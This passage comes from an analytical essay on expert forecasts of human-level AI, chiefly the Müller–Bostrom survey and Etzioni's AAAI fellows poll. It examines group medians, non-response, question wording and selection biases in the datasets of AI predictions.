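| PT-AI | 2023, 2043 (81) | 2048, 2092 (166) | 2080, 2247 (515) |
| AGI | 2022, 2033 (60) | 2040, 2073 (144) | 2065, 2130 (202) |
| EETN | 2020, 2033 (29) | 2050, 2097 (200) | 2093, 2292 (675) |
| TOP100 | 2024, 2034 (33) | 2050, 2072 (110) | 2070, 2168 (342) |
| All four | 2022, 2036 (59) | 2040, 2081 (153) | 2075, 2183 (396) |

The survey's best-known number is the pooled 50% date of 2040, but only the AGI group had that median. The medians of the other three groups were 2048 or 2050. The pooled date is early because the AGI group was the largest. The average of the four group medians, which gives each group the same weight, is 2047. In their abstract, Müller and Bostrom wrote "around 2040-2050", a fairer summary than 2040 alone.

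They had also noted that predictions about AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when people make them. The AGI group's median was close to this, at 28 years ahead. The other groups' medians were 36 or 37 years.

The most-cited authors were in one respect the most confident, since their median 90% date came 20 years after their median 50% date, the smallest gap of the four groups. Counted from 2013, the wait until the 90% date was about 1.5 times the wait until the 50% date, compared with a typical 1.8 for the RAND panels of 1964. Their *mean* 50% date, 2072, was a year earlier than the AGI group's, although their median was ten years later. The AGI group evidently included a few people who expected a very long wait.

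A few such answers explain most of the large standard deviations. For example, 20 of the Greek researchers might have given a 90% date, with 19 of the dates averaging 2150 and one being 5000, the latest year on the menu. The mean would then be about 2292, the published figure, and the standard deviation would be at least 637, close to the published 675. Müller and Bostrom do not report how many Greek respondents gave a date, so this is only a guess, but one person may well have caused most of that spread.

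These figures exclude the two people who ticked "never" for the 10% date, the seven who did so for the 50% date and the 28 who did so for the 90% date. A person who puts the chance of HLMI ever existing at 85% has to tick "never" for 90%, so the last group is easy to misread. If everyone answered all three parts consistently, two respondents put the eventual chance below 10%, five between 10% and 50%, and 21 between 50% and 90%. The other 142, or 84%, thought it at least 90% likely that HLMI would exist one day. At AI@50 six years earlier, 41% of voters had said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. HLMI only requires machines to do most jobs, which is a much lower standard, and the audiences were also different.

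Individual respondents differed widely in their comments. Hiroshi Yamakawa of Fujitsu Laboratories expected HLMI between 2017 and 2025, because he thought neuroscientists would soon work out the remaining principles of the brain. Robert Wenzel had been going to conferences since the 1990s and had seen no significant progress in that time. Benjamin Kuipers thought the most important factor was the "unknown unknowns". He compared AI with David Hilbert's programme to mechanise mathematics, which looked much more plausible in 1900 than in 1935, after Kurt Gödel had proved that it could not fully succeed.

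### Which methods did they favour?

Respondents ticked between four and five options on average, so each percentage is the share who thought an approach might be among the most useful, rather than the share who preferred it to all others.

| Approach | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 48% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures (designs that combine abilities such as memory, planning and perception) | 42% |
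| Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience | 42% |
| Artificial neural networks | 40% |
| Faster computing hardware | 37% |
| Large-scale datasets | 36% |
| Embodied systems | 35% |
| A method nobody knows yet | 33% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29% |
| Evolutionary algorithms or systems | 29% |
| Logic-based systems | 21% |
| No method will ever contribute | 18% |
| Robotics | 4% |

No approach won a majority. Neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets each got between 36% and 40%. Developers later combined all three to build the large language models of the 2020s. The groups differed significantly only on whole brain emulation, which 46% of the AGI group and none of the most-cited authors ticked.

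The 2.6% that Müller and Bostrom report for Bayesian nets, a way of representing probabilities that was popular at the time, must be wrong. The other percentages all fit a total of 169 respondents, but four people would be 2.4% and five would be 3.0%. The true figure may be quite different. For example, 44 people would be 26.0%, which a misplaced decimal point could turn into 2.6%.

The 18% (30 people) who ticked "no method will ever contribute to this aim" are also puzzling, because only seven respondents ticked "never" for the 50% date. At least 23 of the 30 must therefore have given a year by which HLMI was as likely as not, or left that question blank. Some may have meant that no single method would be enough. Others may have been sceptics who wanted somewhere to register their doubts. Tom Ziemke complained in his comment that the first question had no option for people who doubted that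 anyone would ever achieve HLMI.

### What would happen after HLMI?

The third question asked about AI that greatly surpasses every human in *most professions*. It is usually described as being about superintelligence, although it didn't use that word. Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest", which is harder to achieve.

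| Group | Median chance within 2 years of HLMI | Median chance within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 10% | 60% |
| AGI | 15% | 90% |
| EETN | 5% | 55% |
| TOP100 | 5% | 50% |
| All four | 10% | 75% |

Few respondents expected machines to far surpass people very soon after HLMI. The groups disagreed much more about the 30 years after HLMI than they had about HLMI itself. The AGI group was nearly certain that machines would far surpass people in that time, while the most-cited authors thought the odds were about even. Individuals were even further apart. The pooled answers for 30 years had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. Answers spread evenly from 0% to 100% would have had a standard deviation of only 29, so many people must have answered near one end or the other.

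Müller and Bostrom concluded that the experts think superintelligence "is likely to come in a few decades", which is a generous reading of the results. Someone whose views matched the pooled medians would see a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040 and a 75% chance that superintelligence followed within 30 years. Multiplying these gives a 37.5% chance of HLMI by 2040 followed by superintelligence by 2070. The full chance of superintelligence by 2070 is higher, since HLMI could come after 2040 and superintelligence soon after it, but 2070 was nearly six decades away. The same calculation with the medians of the most-cited authors gives 25% by 2080.

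For the fourth question, respondents divided 100% among the five outcomes. The table shows the average percentage each outcome received.

| Group | Extremely good | Good on balance | Roughly neutral | Bad on balance | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 17 | 24 | 23 | 17 | 18 |
| AGI | 28 | 25 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| EETN | 31 | 30 | 20 | 13 | 6 |
| TOP100 | 20 | 40 | 19 | 13 | 8 |
| All four | 24 | 28 | 17 | 13 | 18 |

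Respondents in the pooled sample gave the two bad outcomes a combined 31%, which is the source of the often repeated "one in three". The PT-AI and AGI groups gave them 35% and 36%, but the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors gave them about 20%. Müller and Bostrom call this a difference between "theoretical" and "technical" groups, though they describe most of the AGI group as doing technical work. Both of the more worried groups had also attended conferences that Müller, or both men, had helped to run.

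The question was about the long-run impact of HLMI, although the abstract reports the one-in-three chance of a bad outcome straight after a sentence about superintelligence, and the results appear under the heading "The impact of superintelligence". A respondent who expected machines to match people and then improve no further would have been judging something much less dramatic. Some comments were about that sort of future. One anonymous respondent thought the outcome depended on whether a few owners kept the benefits or society shared them, and added that the lack of meaningful work might cause problems even if everyone was well off. Bill Hibbard was more afraid that machines would allow a small group of people to dominate the rest than that they would wipe out humanity.

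### How did Bostrom use the results?

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) briefly discusses the survey at the end of its first chapter and gives the median dates for all four groups and for the pooled sample. Bostrom kept the questionnaire's definition of the milestone but renamed it "human-level machine intelligence", a term he and Müller had deliberately avoided using with respondents.

For the later questions he showed only the pooled sample and the most-cited authors, so readers could not see how much the AGI group raised the pooled chance of superintelligence. His chart of outcomes for humanity is based on medians, rescaled because the medians of five separate answers need not add up to 100%. A median can hide a worried minority. Bostrom mentioned in a note that the means were significantly different, and gave the mean for an extremely bad outcome as 17.2%. (The averages for the four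 groups also imply about 17%, so the 18% in the paper is probably slightly too high.)

Bostrom thought the respondents were too confident that HLMI would arrive this century, and he considered a 10% chance that it would still not exist by 2075, or even 2100, too low. He also gave higher odds than they did to superintelligence following soon after HLMI, and to the long-run outcome being extremely good or extremely bad. He warned that the samples were small and might not represent experts in general. He drew what he called a weak conclusion, that HLMI has "a fairly sizeable chance of being developed by mid-century" and might come much sooner or much later. He wrote that the surveys at least suggested the topic deserved a closer look. This is more cautious than the paper, in which he and Müller found the experts' views alarming enough to justify research on the risks.

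Brundage (2015), reviewing the book in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, called its treatment of expert opinion "notably clear and level-headed". Much of that caution was missing when the results were presented to a wider public. The NZ Herald introduced the pooled results as "the best predictions" of the AI research community. In a 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom described the respondents as some of the world's leading AI experts and gave the median as 2040 or 2050. He also said the survey had defined human-level as the ability to do "almost any job at least as well as an adult human". The questionnaire had asked about *most* professions, a standard that a machine could meet by doing 60% of them, which is far less than almost any job.

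Some of the survey's numbers have also been misreported. In 2014, *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* listed the pooled dates as those of the most-cited authors, and the AI Impacts catalogue later made the same mistake. Bostrom's table has the correct dates, but the pooled row is directly below the row for the most-cited authors, so someone probably copied the wrong line. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* also has this mistake, and it lists the PT-AI response rate as 43%, which is the number of people who answered, instead of 49%. The mistake about the most-cited authors is more serious because some readers trust that group most. Muehlhauser, who gave the correct dates, considered this group the only sample in any of these surveys that consisted mainly of AI scientists, was not dominated by HLMI enthusiasts and had an objective selection rule.

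Müller and Bostrom planned to publish the raw answers online so that readers could draw their own conclusions. In July 2014 they posted *Questionnaire*, a version of the form that anyone could fill in. In November 2026 the PT-AI results page contained a reference to the paper but no data.

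## What are the objections to the four-group survey, and how good are the replies?

Outsiders can't recalculate the survey's dates for a different mix of respondents without the raw answers, but the published tables are detailed enough to test most of the objections. Some objections are much stronger than others.

### Too many people from AGI conferences

The AGI group received a fifth of Müller and Bostrom's invitations but gave 42% of the answers. Its median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040, the same as the pooled median. The other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050. A pooled median falls between the earliest and latest group medians, so without the AGI group the pooled date would be eight to ten years later.

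A group with less than half of the answers could pull the pooled median all the way to its own, probably because people tend to give round years and many chose exactly 2040. For example, if 65% of the AGI group and 40% of everyone else gave 2040 or an earlier year, the pooled share would be 0.42 × 65 + 0.58 × 40, or just over 50%, and the median would be 2040. Weighting each group by the number of people invited would lower that share to 0.20 × 65 + 0.80 × 40, or 45%, and the median would be later than 2040.

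Müller and Bostrom can fairly reply that they printed the medians for every group and wrote "2040-2050" in their abstract, so the objection applies mainly to people who quote 2040 alone.

J. Mark Bishop, one of the respondents, made a broader objection in a comment that PT-AI published. He wrote that any sample not drawn from a wide range of engineers and technologists who actually work in AI would probably be too optimistic. The medians give this little support. The Greek researchers and the most-cited authors came closest to the sample he wanted, and their median date was only two years later than that of the PT-AI group, who were mostly theorists. A sample of engineers could also be optimistic, because people may choose the field expecting it to succeed. Sam Freed of Sussex commented that he wouldn't be in the field of human-like AI if he were not strongly optimistic about the foreseeable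 future.

### The people who did not answer

Only 29 of the 100 most-cited authors replied, and about 15 of them put the chance of human-level AI by 2050 at 50% or more. Depending on what the other 71 thought, anywhere from about 15 to 86 of the 100 could have held that view.

The same calculation for each group gives these limits:

| Group | Invited | Answers at or before the group's median | Share of those invited, if all the others held later views | Share of those invited, if all the others held earlier views |
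|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 88 | About 22 | 25% | 76% |
| AGI | 111 | About 36 | 32% | 68% |
| EETN | About 250 | About 13 | 5% | 95% |
| TOP100 | 100 | About 15 | 15% | 86% |

The limits are narrowest for the AGI group, whose optimism critics trust least. They are so wide for the Greek researchers that one can infer almost nothing about the association's other members from the median of 2050, unless one assumes that those who answered were typical.

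A moderate difference between those who replied and those who didn't would be enough to move the median date, though nobody thinks the extreme cases are likely. For 2050 to be the median for all 100 authors, about 35 of the 71 who did not reply would have to choose 2050 or an earlier year. If only 20 of them did, 35% of the 100 would have chosen 2050 or earlier, and the median would be later than 2050, though the published figures don't show how much later.

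Müller and Bostrom anticipated this problem. In their letter to the most-cited authors, they wrote that the questionnaire would reflect researchers' actual views only if nearly everybody answered, and they asked people to respond "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise was futile or misguided. The response rate was 31%, so the survey did not meet that standard.

Many of the people who didn't answer may have had reasons unrelated to their opinions about HLMI, since busy people often ignore questionnaires from strangers. In the two conference groups, whose members knew the organisers, 115 of 199 people (58%) answered, compared with 55 of about 350 (16%) in the other two groups.

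But some people stayed out because of their views. Hubert Dreyfus, a PT-AI keynote speaker, refused in writing and let Müller and Bostrom quote him. He called any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided and said it showed no understanding of the failure of all work in AI. "Even just formulating such a questionnaire is biased and is a waste of time," he wrote. Müller and Bostrom called this a characteristic response, which suggests that others refused for similar reasons. Dreyfus could have ticked "never" for all three dates, so his refusal kept a very sceptical answer out of the results.

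To find out what non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random, 11 from the PT-AI group and 17 from the most-cited authors, and urged them by personal email to reply. They left out the AGI group because it already seemed biased towards early dates, and the Greek group because they thought it very similar to the most-cited authors and didn't know which members had answered.

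Three of the 28 replied. Müller and Bostrom reported only how far these answers were from each group's earlier mean and median, but the dates are easy to work out from those differences. The two people from the most-cited authors group gave average dates of 2015, 2025 and 2030 for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The earliest year they could choose was 2012, so neither of their 50% dates can have been later than 2038. The person from the PT-AI group gave 2031 for a 10% chance and around 2247 for a 90% chance. For the 50% date, the difference from the mean implies 2083 and the difference from the median implies 2103. At least one of these must be wrong, but both are at least 35 years later than the group's median.

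Müller and Bostrom concluded that the sample was too small for a confident judgment, but that they had found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later. That conclusion is too generous to their survey. They noted that the PT-AI respondent's 50% date was earlier than the group's mean, but a few very late answers had pushed that mean up to 2092. This person was clearly a sceptic compared with the median, which they use for their headline results.

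The two early answers from the most-cited authors are weak evidence too. If 70% of the silent authors expected HLMI later than the group's median, two of them chosen at random would both be on the early side 9% of the time. If 60% did, the chance would be 16%. The two also weren't a random sample, since 15 of the 17 authors still didn't answer. People who answer after a personal email are probably less hostile to the survey than those who don't, and someone with Dreyfus's opinion of the questionnaire would hardly have answered.

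Later organisers tried to stop people's opinions from affecting whether they answered. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the invitation to its 2023 survey described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that respondents were paid to take part. The response rate was 15%, lower than among the most-cited authors in 2013, but people who ignored the invitation knew less about what they were turning down than those who ignored Müller and Bostrom's letter, which named the topic and the book. AI Impacts also found that respondents who had thought little about the social effects of very capable machines gave the same median risk of human extinction or a similar disaster as the whole sample. Müller and Bostrom could have made a similar comparison using their respondents' ratings of their own expertise, but reported only the averages.

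### Does the questionnaire take HLMI for granted?

Tom Ziemke complained that most of the questionnaire only made sense for people who believed HLMI was possible. Respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point to answer the questions about superintelligence and the effects on humanity. Ziemke thought it odd to force this assumption on non-believers, and expected it to make the answers very difficult to interpret.

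This objection is weak when applied to the dates, because respondents could answer "never", and only seven did when asked by what year human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing. Conditional questions are also normal in forecasting, since people can estimate how much damage a flood would do without expecting one.

Bishop's comment shows that Ziemke was right about the interpretation, though. Bishop wrote that his doubts forced him to answer "never" to the question about dates and zero to the one about superintelligence. He gave the zero because he rejected the assumption that HLMI would exist, so it doesn't show what he thought would happen if it did. His zero and any others like it would have lowered the pooled mean, so the 62% chance of superintelligence within 30 years may be slightly too low.

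The assumption could still have affected the dates by discouraging sceptics from answering. But even if these sceptics had all answered "never", the published medians would have stayed the same, because Müller and Bostrom left such answers out. Only the number of "never" answers indicates how many experts doubted that HLMI would ever come, and it excludes people who refused to take part.

Other respondents thought the wording was too vague:

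- Rolf Pfeifer was unsure what "most human professions" meant. He pointed out that new professions appear all the time, and that the whole range of them will have changed by the time something like HLMI arrives, if it ever does.
- Richard Sutton, a leading machine learning researcher, objected that the questions seemed to compare machines with people who had no technological help. He also asked what the impact on humanity was supposed to be compared with. "The questions invite us not to think carefully," he wrote.
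- Bridget Cooper found the questions full of assumptions and wasn't sure of the value of "all this guessing". She thought machines were much less likely to take over professions dominated by women, so perhaps only men's jobs would be lost.

These objections would move the date in different directions. If a separate program for each profession counts, as one respondent had wondered, HLMI comes earlier. If machines have to match people who are themselves using the best software available, the target rises whenever software improves, and HLMI comes later. Pfeifer's point could move the date either way, because the new professions might be easier or harder to automate than the old ones. The fairest criticism is that the 170 respondents were predicting the arrival of somewhat different machines, so some of the spread in their answers comes from interpreting the question differently.

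Müller and Bostrom noticed that many more comments were about the difficulty of asking good questions than about the difficulty of predicting.

### Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows

Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, made the sharpest public attack on the survey in a September 2016 article for MIT Technology Review, *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. He thought Bostrom's book was behind many alarming headlines and objected that the pooled survey was its main source of data on when human-level AI would arrive. He also complained that Bostrom did not give the response rates or the wording of the questions, or explain why he relied on data collected in Greece.

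The complaint about missing information doesn't apply to the paper, which gives the response rates and reproduces the whole questionnaire. The complaint about Greece doesn't help Etzioni's case either. The PT-AI conference, held in Thessaloniki, and the Greek association together account for 69 of the 170 answers, but both groups gave later dates than the pooled sample, and the pooled median would still be 2040 without them. Etzioni named only these two groups and did not mention the most-cited authors, the group closest to the leading researchers he wanted to hear from.

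Etzioni then reported a poll of his own. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had sent one anonymous question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, an honour for people with a long record of important work in the field. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every area, with social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among them. It then asked when "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) gives the same results as the article. There were 80 replies, a response rate of 41%, and the percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

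| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows and concluded that 92.5% of respondents considered superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Forty-four fellows gave their names, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig. One fellow commented that it would most likely take centuries, "but not never". Someone who expected superintelligence in 2045 had to choose the same answer as this fellow, so we can't tell from the poll how many of the 54 thought it was centuries away.

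The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review. Their main point was that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat to humanity, the subject of his headline. Müller and Bostrom had asked, and more than half of the most-cited authors who responded gave at least a 15% chance that the overall effect of HLMI would be bad or extremely bad.

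Dafoe and Russell also argued that Etzioni's results were what one would expect from the earlier survey. More than half of Bostrom's respondents had put the date for even a 50% chance of human-level AI more than 25 years away, and superintelligence is harder to achieve. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" and was annoyed to find his answer counted as evidence that he wasn't worried. Bostrom also thought the survey's medians gave too little probability to late dates. Dafoe and Russell thought that ignoring a possible catastrophe because it was more than 25 years away made no more sense for AI than for climate change.

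### Both surveys can be right

The two polls differed in almost everything except their subject:

| | Most-cited authors, 2013 | AAAI fellows, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 29 of 100 | 80 of 193 |
| Machine | Does most professions as well as a typical human | Much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field |
| Type of question | Dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | One of four periods |
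| Result on timing | 50% chance by 2050 | 92.5% said more than 25 years or never |
| Result on harm | An average of 21% for the two bad outcomes | Not asked |

Someone whose views matched the medians of the most-cited authors would see a 10% chance of HLMI by 2024 and a 50% chance by 2050. They would also see a 5% chance that machines will far surpass people within 2 years of HLMI, and a 50% chance within 30 years. Etzioni's 25-year period ends in 2041. The chance of HLMI by then is below 50%, and the chance of superintelligence must be lower still, because HLMI would have to arrive early and superintelligence follow quickly. If the probabilities rise in straight lines between the published figures, the chance of superintelligence by 2041 is about 8%. The same person would therefore have told Etzioni "more than 25 years" without changing their views.

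Russell, for example, answered both surveys. In his comment to Müller and Bostrom, he wrote that progress was rapid and that it was time for the field "to grow up".

The fellows do seem to have been more sceptical in one respect, since a quarter of them said "never", while only 4% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents ticked "never" for a 50% chance of HLMI. But someone can doubt that machines will ever have much more wisdom and social skill than the best people and still expect them to do most jobs. Etzioni's survey also has a non-response problem. If the 113 fellows who didn't reply had all expected superintelligence within 25 years, the 74 who didn't expect it by then would be only 38% of those asked.

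Etzioni could reasonably say that few of the fellows who replied expected superintelligence soon, but his headline went further than that. So did the alternative headline Dafoe and Russell suggested, that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable, since a fellow who thought superintelligence was only 60% likely ever to arrive could well have chosen "more than 25 years".

The same answers about harm can also sound reassuring or alarming, depending on which figures a writer picks. Two years before the dispute, Muehlhauser reported in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) that the most-cited authors gave "on balance good" the highest average probability, 40%, and existential catastrophe 8%. Both summaries are accurate, but neither Muehlhauser nor Dafoe and Russell mentioned that 71 of the 100 authors had not replied.

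Muehlhauser's article also shows that the argument about risk depended little on the date. He wrote that he and Bostrom both expected HLMI later than AI scientists tended to, and that they wanted research to start early because it would probably take several decades. Roman Yampolskiy had gone further in his comment on the questionnaire, calling the date completely irrelevant, whether 20 or 500 years away.

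Etzioni's position was close to this. He said in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition* (Carmichael, 2016) that it was reasonable to think about malevolent AI on a timescale of 50 to 100 years or more. On 2 November 2016 he responded to Dafoe and Russell and apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work and that claims about the risk should rest on data, but said they still differed on many details.

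### Which objections change the date?

The objection about the AGI group is the only one whose effect on the date can be calculated. As a single figure for the views of AI researchers in general, 2050 is better than 2040, although it comes from only 55 people in the Greek and most-cited groups.

The missing responses make that figure much less certain. Refusals like Dreyfus's are a reason to suspect that the true median was later than 2050, and three late replies are too few to rule that out or to estimate how much later. The vague definition also adds uncertainty, but it gives no reason to prefer a later date to an earlier one.

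The complaint about Greek data fails, as does the claim that the questionnaire forced people to predict HLMI. Etzioni's poll does not refute the survey either, because most of the fellows gave the answer that someone who accepted the survey's dates would give.

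## Did the choice of respondents make the dates too early?

Leaving the AGI group out of the 2012–2013 survey would move its pooled 50% date eight to ten years later. That correction is right only if the AGI group was too optimistic and the other three groups were not. But nearly everyone who answered the early polls had chosen to work on AI or to attend an event about it, so the other dates could be too early for the same reason.

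Surveying people in the field could make the dates too early even if nobody reasons badly. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats a person's forecast as depending partly on knowledge of AI and partly on unrelated traits, such as a hopeful temperament. Hopeful people are more likely to join the field. Suppose that half of 1,000 equally well-informed students expect human-level AI within 40 years. If 10% of that half go into AI research but only 5% of the others do, the field gains 50 optimists and 25 sceptics. Two-thirds of the new researchers then expect human-level AI within 40 years, although nobody has learned anything new. The same selection happens again when AI researchers decide whether to specialise in AGI.

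People also tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) notes that managers are often good at estimating the length of projects they are not directly involved in. AGI researchers were directly involved, so they had more reason to make this mistake than someone who worked on speech recognition and had no plans to build a general system.

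The opposing argument is that the people closest to the work know the most about it. *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (Grace, 2015) suggests that if human-level AI is near, AGI researchers might notice first, other AI researchers would learn some of what they know, and the public would find out last. AGI researchers would then give the earliest dates and the public the latest. The two biases predict the same order, so we can't use it to determine which group is right.

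Armstrong and Sotala gave reasons to doubt that working on AGI helps much in predicting when it will arrive. Research on expert judgment suggests that experts do well at repetitive tasks with quick feedback, but human-level AI would arrive only once, and forecasters might wait decades to learn whether they were right. Experts are also better at predicting how long a known amount of work will take than at predicting when someone will have a new idea. One of their examples was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem from 1859 whose solution date nobody in 2012 could sensibly estimate. If human-level AI needed ideas of that kind, AGI researchers had little advantage in predicting its date. These are reasons to expect large errors, but the errors could make the dates too late as well as too early.

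### A collection of 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala tested some of these ideas on published predictions. The predictions came from a literature search that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter did for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, including arguments that it was impossible. Of these, 95 gave or implied a date for human-level AI.

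Few of the predictions were in a convenient form, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He used the 50% date where there was one, the midpoint of a range, and the median of a survey. If a prediction was only about a partly human-level or a superintelligent machine, he used its date unchanged. He had to judge whether phrases like "within thirty years" meant a range or an end date.

About a third of the predictions (34 of 95) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years after the prediction was made. Fifteen had failed by 2012, and their waiting times were similar to those of the rest. Armstrong and Sotala took the clustering as weak evidence that people prefer to predict AI about twenty years ahead, too far away for anyone to prove them wrong during their current career.

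The cluster doesn't show that people gave the same waiting time whatever the year, which would make their dates uninformative about AI. The coding may have created part of the cluster, since someone who said "within 40 years" could be recorded as predicting 20. The collection also missed many early sceptics. According to *AI timeline predictions*, the 2012 blog post that first presented the data, people in the early days of computing were very willing to call AI impossible, which gave Armstrong no date to record. By the 2000s, similar people were more likely to say "in a century or two". The collection therefore makes the early decades look more optimistic than they were.

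The surveys don't show the same cluster. In the polls that asked for three dates, the median 50% dates were 24 to 39 years ahead, and only Kruel's, at 24, falls in the 16–25 range. A looser version of the idea, suggested by Muehlhauser, fits the surveys better. He suggested that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive may say 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner seems unreasonable and anything later overconfident. This habit would affect sceptics and enthusiasts alike, so choosing different respondents would not remove it.

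### Did people predict AI just in time for themselves?

Another popular theory, known as the Maes-Garreau law, is that people expect AI to arrive shortly before they die, perhaps because they hope it will save them. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces it to Pattie Maes of MIT. She reportedly looked up public predictions of when people could upload their minds to a computer and found that the dates matched the years in which the predictors would turn seventy, but nobody kept the data.

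Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions. In 12 of them (22%), the predicted date was within five years of the predictor's expected death. That share is unremarkable, because 20% would fall within this ten-year window if the differences between the two dates were spread evenly over fifty years.

AI Impacts used a simpler test on an edited version of the data. If everyone expected AI to arrive at the end of their own life, at about age 80, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of 50 years and a 70-year-old a wait of 10. The correlation between age and predicted wait would then be close to −1. In the data it was −0.017, practically zero.

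Wishful thinking could still take other forms, and AI Impacts suggested checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. The 2012–2013 survey allows a rough check by group. The Greek researchers and the most-cited authors gave the two good outcomes the highest probability, about 60%, but had the latest median date, 2050. The AGI group gave those outcomes 53% and had the earliest median date. Four groups are too few to settle the question, but there is no sign here that hope produced the early dates.

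### The comparison of experts with non-experts

Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts and non-experts made nearly the same predictions. In their data, 21 of 62 experts (34%) and 13 of 33 non-experts (39%) put human-level AI 16–25 years away, and they concluded that expertise made no visible difference. If they were right, this would count against both the selection argument and the argument that insiders know more, since both imply that the two groups' predictions should differ.

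A spreadsheet mistake affected the comparison of experts and non-experts in Armstrong and Sotala (2012). Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public data had no column for expertise. It did have a column for how each person had arrived at the prediction, with eight options, including "expert authority". Exactly 62 entries had that label. The label seems to have covered experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on experts, while experts who used a model or an argument went into the other group. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error.

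Ben Goertzel, who chaired the 2009 AGI conference, was classed as a non-expert. Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the 1970 *Life* article quoting Minsky, was classed as an expert. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, were in both groups. Grace found only about ten obviously misplaced entries among the 95, but thought the two groups were too muddled for anyone to learn much about experts from them.

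### How far apart were the groups?

AI Impacts had already cleaned up the collection. It removed surveys, because the original counted a survey of dozens of people the same as one person's remark. It also removed duplicates, repeated predictions by one person within ten years, and entries that were not about general AI, and it added a few missing predictions. This left 65 predictions. The median of Armstrong's dates stayed at 2030, while the mean rose from 2040 to 2046.

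AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* then divided the predictors into four groups and changed the dating method, using the earliest year by which a statement implied that human-level AI was more likely than not. Armstrong also redid his analysis for the four groups, and Grace published the percentages. The counts in the last two columns below are the ones that fit those percentages.

| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median date, since 2000 | 10–25 years ahead, all periods | More than 75 years ahead, all periods |
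|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 7 of 13 | 1 of 13 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 6 of 22 | 5 of 22 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 | 7 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| All | 41 | 2042 | 21 of 58 | 13 of 58 |

The median dates given by AGI researchers and other AI researchers are 18 years apart. According to Grace, about 85% of the AGI researchers, which must be 11 of the 13, gave an earlier date than the median AI researcher. If the two groups held the same views, a lead at least that large would occur by chance only about one time in twenty.

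This gap deserves less trust than that figure suggests, partly because people made these predictions over at least twelve years and AI Impacts had not checked whether the AGI researchers had made theirs earlier. Someone who said "in 30 years" in 2001 was predicting 2031, and someone who said it in 2012 was predicting 2042, so people with identical views could look eleven years apart. Armstrong's percentages avoid this problem because they count years from each prediction. They also show AGI researchers as more optimistic, but a difference as large as that between 7 of 13 and 6 of 22 would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

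The other reason is that one of Grace's colleagues sorted the people quickly, mostly from what he knew of them and their fields. He didn't think he had looked at the dates first, but he probably already knew some of the dates. Grace suspected that he called people futurists partly because they were confident about futuristic technology, which would make futurists look optimistic by definition. The median of 2101 for "others" also comes from only six people.

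AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* reports that the gap between the AGI and AI groups' predictions was about five years among their most optimistic members and at least sixty among their least optimistic. The planning fallacy would produce this pattern if it halved every waiting time, since a wait of 10 years would become 5 and a wait of 120 would become 60. But Grace compared the curves with what we would expect under each explanation and found that selection and better knowledge would produce similar ones.

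### Public statements and survey answers

A reader of Armstrong's 2012 post suggested separating predictions that people chose to publish from survey answers, because people who think AI is near have more reason to talk about it. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* estimates that this bias makes median dates less than a decade earlier. The bias should be much weaker in surveys, where sceptics are asked too.

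AI Impacts estimated the effect by comparing seven sets of survey answers with public statements by similar people. For example, the median date was 2040 among AGI-09 respondents and 2033 in AGI researchers' public statements. AI Impacts concluded that surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements did.

That conclusion depends partly on an inconsistent figure. The largest difference was for Bainbridge's contributors, whose date of 2085 was 23 years later than the median of 2062 for statements by "others". But elsewhere the same page gives that median as 2101, which would make Bainbridge's date 16 years earlier than the statements. In the other six comparisons, the survey date was later in two (by 7 and 11 years), earlier in one (by 2 years), and within a wide range in three. The surveys may well have escaped some of the bias in public statements, but a decade is a rough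 guess at the difference.

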